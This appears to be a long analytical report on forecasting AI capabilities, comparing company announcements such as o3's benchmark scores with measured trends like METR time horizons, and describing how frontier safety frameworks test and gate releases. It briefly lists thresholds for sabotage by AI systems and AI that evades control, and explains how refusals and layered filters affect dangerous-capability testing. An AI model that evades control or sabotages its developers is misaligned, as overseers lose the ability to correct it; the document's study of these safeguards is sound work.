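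Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the demonstration showed working software, but the first design failed too often to release. This is plausible. If each step works 95% of the time, a five-step request succeeds only 77% of the time, which is enough for a filmed demonstration but far too low for an assistant that sends messages on a user's behalf. In January 2026, nineteen months after the demonstration, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, and again promised the more personal Siri for that year.

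When Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025, it also announced Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that was still in training. Meta reported that Behemoth beat leading competitors on several science and mathematics tests. Within weeks, the press reported delays, and Meta had still not released the model at the end of 2025. By autumn 2026, ARC Prize was listing Muse Spark, a Meta model from another family.

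Meta said it would release Behemoth but did not, though it had already used the model as a teacher to train the smaller Maverick. The same announcement gave a misleading account of Maverick's performance. It cited Maverick's place in a public ranking based on users' votes, but the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version.

### OpenAI's o3

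The best-documented gap between an announced model and a released one concerns o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI presented it on 20 December 2024 and opened it to safety testers the same day. The Interconnects article *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reported that the public could expect a smaller version, o3-mini, in late January, and OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would no longer release the full o3 on its own. He reversed that decision in April, and OpenAI released the model on the 16th.

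| Test | Announced, December 2024 | Released version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract puzzles | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 25.2% | About 10% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.7% | 83.3% |

Willison recorded the December scores for the competition and the science questions in live notes on the presentation, and OpenAI published the April scores. These scores fell by only four or five points, while those on the two tests that had attracted the most attention fell much further.

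ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation ran the preview of o3 on 100 non-public puzzles. The system generated 6 samples per puzzle in the cheaper setting, at an estimated $26 a puzzle, and 1,024 in the expensive one, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

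After the release, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported the lower scores and listed five differences between the preview and the released o3. OpenAI had confirmed that they were different models. The released model used less computation per question, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The preview had trained on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, but the released model had no direct training on them. Unlike the preview, which handled only text, the released model could also take in images.

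Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because they all changed at once. Computation clearly mattered, since the same preview scored almost 12 points higher when it used 172 times as much. The training puzzles may have mattered too, but ARC Prize never tested a preview that had not seen them. It publishes those puzzles for training, so OpenAI broke no rule by using them.

The released model also had a "high" effort setting, at which it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. It answered the easier puzzles first, and its score is about 30% if every missing answer counts as wrong. Quoting the 82% alone could unintentionally mislead readers, because it looks like a match for the December result. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

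An independent organisation had measured the December score correctly, so readers could trust that the number was real, but this did not guarantee that they would be able to buy the system it had tested.

FrontierMath, created by Epoch AI, contains original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI's own test of the released version, published on 18 April, gave about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, or that the problems may have differed (an earlier set had 180 problems and the later one 290).

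The change of problems cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all of the old problems, the same system would have scored at least 45 / 290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed every new one. So the new problems account for at most about two thirds of the drop, and the rest must come from the model, the scaffold or the computation. OpenAI's December announcement also included a result of 10% or less, obtained in some less generous setting. That figure would have been a good forecast of the released system's score, but the 25% figure became better known.

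OpenAI was more closely involved with this test than readers first knew. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, while Epoch AI held back a separate set. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, though a verbal agreement is weak protection for a result that changed so many people's expectations. Differences in computation and scaffolds would be enough to explain a gap of this size.

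Later models passed both scores announced for o3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, released to the public in August 2025, solved 25% of FrontierMath in Epoch's standard test and 29% when allowed ten times as many tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 a puzzle. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* compares this with roughly $4,500 for a similar score a year earlier. The announced scores thus predicted the released o3's performance poorly, but matched fairly well what the public could use eight to twelve months later.

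By November 2026, o3's scores were no longer unusual. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 each reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with downloadable weights, had scored 87.5%, the same score that cost OpenAI thousands of dollars a puzzle in 2024. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's main set. This isn't strictly comparable with o3's 25%, because Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Corrections on that scale could easily move a score by several points, but probably not from 25% to 87%.

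### The automated research intern

Companies also announce goals for what their models will do by a certain date. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

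Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use the system. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on it at list prices, and agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the second figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A failed run adds as much to the total as a successful run of the same length.

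Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge tasks that its researchers had given to agents, and found that the success rate rose between January and July 2026 for most task lengths. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis also left out cases with an uncertain outcome, so the true success rate could be higher or lower. Fewer researchers came to internal help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is less direct but may be more convincing, because nobody was using the sessions to measure anything.

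These results make it likely that OpenAI has a useful research assistant. They are weaker evidence that it has met its goal as defined, since four to eight hours is much less than "a few days". The definition also gives no success rate, so a system that completes only a fifth of such tasks could be said to meet it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

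OpenAI's motives do not show whether its claim to have met the goal is true. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had at the same time published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The claim both impresses investors and supports his argument.

An outside check would be fairly simple to design. A group with no stake in the result could collect 60 research tasks that had each taken skilled people two to four days, keep them from the developer, and fix the pass mark in advance. The group would log every human intervention while the agents worked, and graders would mark the results without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced them. If the agents completed half the tasks, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to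 distinguish a system that usually fails at such tasks from one that usually succeeds. The main expense would be the human baseline, which requires 120 to 240 days of skilled work. The tasks would also have to resemble OpenAI's real research without exposing its secrets.

### Announcements that promised too little

A released system can fall short of its announcement in some ways and exceed it in others. The released o3 scored lower than the preview, but OpenAI's system card describes abilities that the text-only preview lacked. The model could crop and transform images, search the web and run Python code while reasoning. Despite its lower scores, the released version was better for analysing a photographed chart.

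Google understated its progress on context windows. In December 2023, when Gemini 1.0 could handle about 32,000 tokens, Google said only that future versions would have larger context windows. Ten weeks later it announced a version that could handle a million tokens. According to a Coconote transcript of its May 2024 conference, Google presented this as a breakthrough. The company may have been unsure in December that the method would work, or it may have wanted to surprise its competitors.

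OpenAI seems to have underestimated the appeal of GPT-4o's image generation, a minor part of the original announcement. When the feature finally came out, so many people used it that the company had to limit use within days. OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities was also more cautious than its finding a few weeks later.

Some products have no advance announcement. Nano Banana, one of Google's most popular AI products, appeared in August 2025 under that nickname on a public site where users compare anonymous models. Google did not confirm that it was the maker until it released the model two weeks later.

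### Why these cases give no failure rate

These thirteen promises are famous, and whether people remember a promise can depend on how it turned out, so the two outright failures among them do not show that about 15% of AI announcements fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies make 200 promises and keep 180. Journalists find broken promises more newsworthy, so they write retrospectives about 16 of the 20 failures but only 18 of the 180 successes. A reader who collects these articles finds 16 failures in 34 cases, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%. The bias can also run the other way, because a minor feature can disappear without anyone writing about it.

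The result also depends on how long a company has to keep its promise. At the end of 2023, Google had delivered two of its four Gemini goals. By the end of 2026, it had delivered all four in some form. A vague promise without a deadline will almost always count as kept eventually, so a company's record of kept promises may partly reflect how carefully it avoids details.

A better study would cover every promise made at a complete set of events, such as all the main developer conferences of one year. Researchers would define in advance what counts as keeping each promise, then check the results after six, twelve and twenty-four months. Bayus and colleagues did something close to this in their study of late software. A similar study of AI would need a separate score for quality, because a model released on time can differ from the one announced, as o3's customers found.

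## Do measured trends predict future systems better than announcements do?

An outsider can also anticipate what a model will be like without relying on its developer's description, by measuring earlier models, looking for a regular pattern in the results and extending it to a future date. Developers do this themselves, and it works very well for loss, a model's average prediction error.

### Scaling laws

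A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found that loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. The version that OpenAI later used for GPT-4 is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c,

where *C* is the computation spent on training, and researchers fit the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to small training runs. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss, *c*, remains however large the model gets. The rest shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computation.

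With invented values of 1.7 for *c* and 0.15 for *b*, a small run with a loss of 2.5 has a reducible loss of 0.8. Ten times the computation multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. Four such increases bring it down to 0.2, for a total loss of 1.9. A developer can therefore estimate the result of a run it can afford only once from runs that use a ten-thousandth of the computation.

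OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast of this kind. The company fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It predicted the final loss shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, and the prediction was almost exactly right.

A developer cannot tell from a model's loss whether it can write a working program, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A small fall could come from better spelling, better arithmetic or a little of everything. So OpenAI tried to predict one of GPT-4's skills directly, its pass rate on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected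 on the easiest group.

Another test in the report required models to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test. Extrapolating from that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The full GPT-3 model of 2020 solved about 80% of three-digit additions, while the next-largest version solved only a small fraction of them. Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in their 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

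In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If accuracy per digit rises steadily through 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. The model improves smoothly, but its score starts near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

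This explains many of the jumps, though perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain value, even when they used smoother scores. Users often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in that score is a real change for them even if its cause is gradual. A developer can see progress before the jump by looking at the probabilities a small model assigns to the correct digits, but an outsider who has only published pass rates may see none until the jump happens.

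### How METR estimates a time horizon

Outsiders therefore need a measure that keeps rising steadily while models go from very low to perfect scores on one test after another. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The evaluators first time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

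P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

In August 2025, the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that *k* is about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The choice of success rate matters a lot to a customer, since GPT-5's horizon is more than five times as long at 50% as at 80%.

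A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knows the project would often need less time.

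### From 27 hours to next November

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) gives the latest figures. The time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If a horizon starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *h* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. Starting from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecast for November 2027 is 27 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 272 hours, almost seven 40-hour work weeks. With the older doubling time of seven months, it is about 89 hours, a little over two work weeks. The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year.

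An error in the starting point affects the forecast less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked an earlier set of METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The 27 hours could then be 12 or 62. But at the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in just over four months, so the error would shift the forecast's dates by only that much. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in either direction would still put the November 2027 forecast anywhere from about 220 to 350 hours.

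The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look too fast while models passed through that range. GPT-5 was already well beyond it in August 2025, so the unevenness probably doesn't explain the more recent acceleration.

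METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and METR acknowledges that it cannot tell from such data where growth would level off. Growth could slow if chips, money or suitable training tasks run short, or speed up if AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the company's internal evidence on whether AI is speeding up progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found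 most informative, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the trend will change.

### When models outgrow the test

Long tasks are scarce because they take so much skilled work to make. Having two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, before any model is tested. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. If a model succeeds on half of 31 independent tasks, its success rate still has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this collection, so it needed new tasks to report a measurement of 27 hours.

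The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty with hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

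The first revision alone changes a forecast considerably. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of eight months gives 45 minutes after a year, while 4.7 months gives 94. The faster estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but it still failed to predict the next two models.

AISI could not measure how far the models had beaten the trend, because its collection had only six tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the evaluators could not find the limit of its ability. Six successes out of six are also weak evidence of reliability, because a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would solve all six about one time in twenty. AISI could not calculate a horizon without limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the models can do. AISI says its curve is neither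 a prediction nor a fixed law.

### ARC-AGI-3

A trend can fail badly on a single benchmark, as the game-based test ARC-AGI-3 shows. A model earns credit for each level it completes, and earns more the fewer actions it needs compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By the end of July, the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%.

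An outsider could have drawn many curves through those results, and the table extends two of them. Both use 0.4%, the score of the earlier GPT-5.5, as the starting point for March. The measured scores are for GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both on the standard scaffold.

| Date | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 12% | 28% | 62.7% |
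| November 2026 | 15% | 64% | 70.3% |

The S-shaped curve comes close in November, but it was far too low for September, and in July nobody had a good reason to prefer it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the source of the September score (Fortune reported 66%), calls the result a "step-function change". Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With OpenAI's own scaffold, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. One would expect a sudden rise in the score if the difficulty lies in understanding the game at all.

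Any trend in scores on this test partly reflects changes in scaffolds. The standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A forecaster who mixed the two kinds of result would have mistaken the difference for several months of progress in models.

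A model also reached the test's maximum score within eight months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's scaffold, so no later model can score higher. Forecasters then have to switch to a harder benchmark, which again has few past results.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Even an accurate benchmark forecast may poorly predict what customers get. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which suits them to reinforcement learning, and other skills may not have sped up as much.

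METR's November update included work that is harder to check. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's ratings still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

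*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between AI time horizons inferred from benchmark scores and those measured in real work, using data OpenAI and Google published on the outcomes of tasks their staff gave to AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The comparison is rough. The benchmark horizons are converted from Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and METR did not measure them directly. Employees know their projects, so a task that takes them an hour might take METR's freelancers most of a day. They may also hand over tasks that no one could complete. These differences could explain a good part of the gap, though a factor of 33 is large. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and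 October 2026, which matters more for forecasting. Forecasters could correct for a constant gap by dividing by 33, but if the gap keeps widening, the benchmark will become steadily less informative about ordinary work.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, when AI would reach various milestones. According to the institute's 2025 review, the superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and the experts about 9%, but AI achieved it that July.

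Forecasts that extend measured trends have tended to be more accurate than announcements, at least over short periods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published by Govind Pimpale and colleagues in February 2025, estimated how models' general ability rises over time and how success on agent tasks rises with general ability. The method was also checked on older models. The forecast was that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best published result at that point was about 81%, so the forecast was too high but close enough to be useful for planning a year ahead.

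Arguments for expecting a break from the trend have a weaker record. Before the summer of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, possibly an eight-hour time horizon by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

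METR's November update, about 470 days after GPT-5's release, provides a test of those rates. Extending GPT-5's horizon at the long-run average of 210 days per doubling gives about 11 hours, less than half of the 27 that METR reported. The recent rate of 135 days gives about 25 hours, very close to the reported figure. Some of this accuracy must be luck, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

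The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development. Readers in tdo's thread compared it with events that August. It predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of the month, but the actual figure was 75%. Its steepest curve had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, and GPT-5 had so far managed 25 minutes. In November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up of research inside Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam calculated that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because AI that reliably completes only short tasks can still speed up research a lot if it completes enormous numbers of them.

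### What announcements and trends add to each other

Measured trends predict better than announcements how capable the best public models will be in general within about a year, on tasks that software can check. Trends do not depend on any one company keeping its word. Meta never released Behemoth in 2025, but other companies' models soon commonly matched the science and mathematics scores Meta had promised for it. However, trends are nearly useless for predicting whether Siri will read a user's messages by spring, what a model will cost or whether its voice mode will work in Europe. The developer's announcement, though flawed, is the best evidence available for these, because only the developer knows its plans.

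An announcement can also be the first sign that a trend is about to break. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 was far above any sensible extrapolation from earlier results. The released o3 fell well short of that score, but GPT-5 matched it eight months after the announcement, so a forecast based only on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong about 2025. The announcement was informative because it came with a new method, long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and with an outside measurement on ARC-AGI-1.

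Results from unreleased models can also help with forecasting, because METR's chart covers only public models, which may trail a developer's internal ones by months. When OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture, outsiders got evidence about the next point on the chart before anyone could measure it. One proof isn't enough to calculate a time horizon, but it can justify expecting the upper end of a forecast.

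A reader can compare the company's claim with the trend. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, announces in November 2026 that its model will complete 160-hour tasks half the time and will be on sale in March. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best public models should reach about 58 hours by then. Larkfield is claiming 2.7 times as much, which would put it about five months ahead of the trend. That is possible, as ARC-AGI-3 showed, but a reader should expect Larkfield to name a new method or let someone else run the test, and should check whether its human times come from newcomers or from its own engineers. If Larkfield had claimed 60 hours instead, the reader would have learned almost nothing new from the announcement except the release month.

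## How does a developer decide whether an unreleased model is safe to release?

A developer may miss its announced release month because of what its own safety tests find. The leading developers have published policies on how they test a model for the worst dangers and who then decides whether to release it. These policies define terms such as "High" and "Critical", so a reader who knows these definitions can learn more from a company's warning.

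### From a named harm to a decision

The policies differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer names a harm, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon with the model's help.
2. It defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this harm becomes a serious possibility.
3. It tests the model, using elicitation to bring out the best performance the model is capable of.
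4. It concludes that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the tests cannot rule it out.
5. If the model has reached the threshold or may have, the developer adds safeguards.
6. Testers attack the safeguards to find out whether they hold.
7. Someone with authority decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which functions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model can therefore pass every test under the framework and still give bad medical advice or help a scammer write emails. OpenAI handles such problems under other rules.

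A model is at the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

Testing these thresholds directly would mean helping someone build a weapon, so developers use substitutes. One of OpenAI's is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without hands-on laboratory experience. OpenAI set the warning score for this test in advance at 80%, which is what experts score as a group when their most common answer to each question is used. If a model exceeds the warning scores on such tests, OpenAI can order slower checks, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

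Elicitation matters because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that can't answer it. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported that the model got 63% of these questions right, well below the warning score, but refused to answer many of them. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. For some other tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely refuses. Under the framework, testers also use the best available scaffold and the highest effort setting. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because attackers may later find better ways to use the model.

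Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. One working attack on a well-defended system is strong evidence of ability, but a series of failures may only mean that the testers stopped too early. If a model fails all *n* of a set of equally hard, independent tasks, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on seven challenges of its hardest grade, and the model solved none. With *n* = 7, the formula gives 35%, so the model might still solve about a third of such challenges. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 5%.

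A developer that "cannot rule out" that its model has reached the threshold may hold any of a wide range of beliefs. It may think the model probably has but lack proof, or think this unlikely but have only weak tests. A careful developer prepares the same safeguards in both cases, so outsiders cannot tell from the safeguards which it believes.

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Suppose a model and a separate filter would each block 90% of harmful requests if used alone. If they fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get through both. If the same trick defeats both, up to 10% get through. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely.

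### Thresholds and decision-makers at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose to OpenAI's document. The table compares the versions from April 2025 (OpenAI), July 2026 (Anthropic) and September 2025 (Google DeepMind).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
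| What follows if a model reaches one | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Planned protections for each threshold, and stronger ones recommended for the whole industry | A written safety argument before general release |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Internal governance bodies |

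At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees its leaders' decisions. Anthropic's two decision-makers inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The decision-makers need approval from both the board and the Trust only if a major part of their case is that other developers' models create similar risks anyway. Anthropic also promises public reviews of some of its risk reports by outsiders, but the reviewers can only comment.

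The companies also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, or if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. METR's central estimate of the speed-up in progress is close to a doubling, so Anthropic's verdict could depend on which earlier period it uses for comparison and how much of the change it attributes to AI. A doubling would still be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

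Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A company can hold back a model for a danger its policy doesn't list, so the policies are an incomplete guide to what will delay a release.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pause at a threshold. The first version of its policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

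Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. But every developer can reason this way, in which case nobody stops. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but such evidence will be scarce when competitors keep their best models internal. OpenAI's framework also allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

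### GPT-6 Astra from warning to release

OpenAI had issued similar warnings before the one about Astra. In June 2025 it described how it was preparing for models that might reach High in biology, and the following month it classified a product at that level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI therefore began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that category.

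On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The two earlier warnings had given outsiders good reason to expect a definite finding within months, and it came after 25 days. The post contained no test scores or release date. OpenAI described stricter isolation and monitoring, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. Outsiders could reasonably predict that OpenAI would restrict the model's hacking functions at launch.

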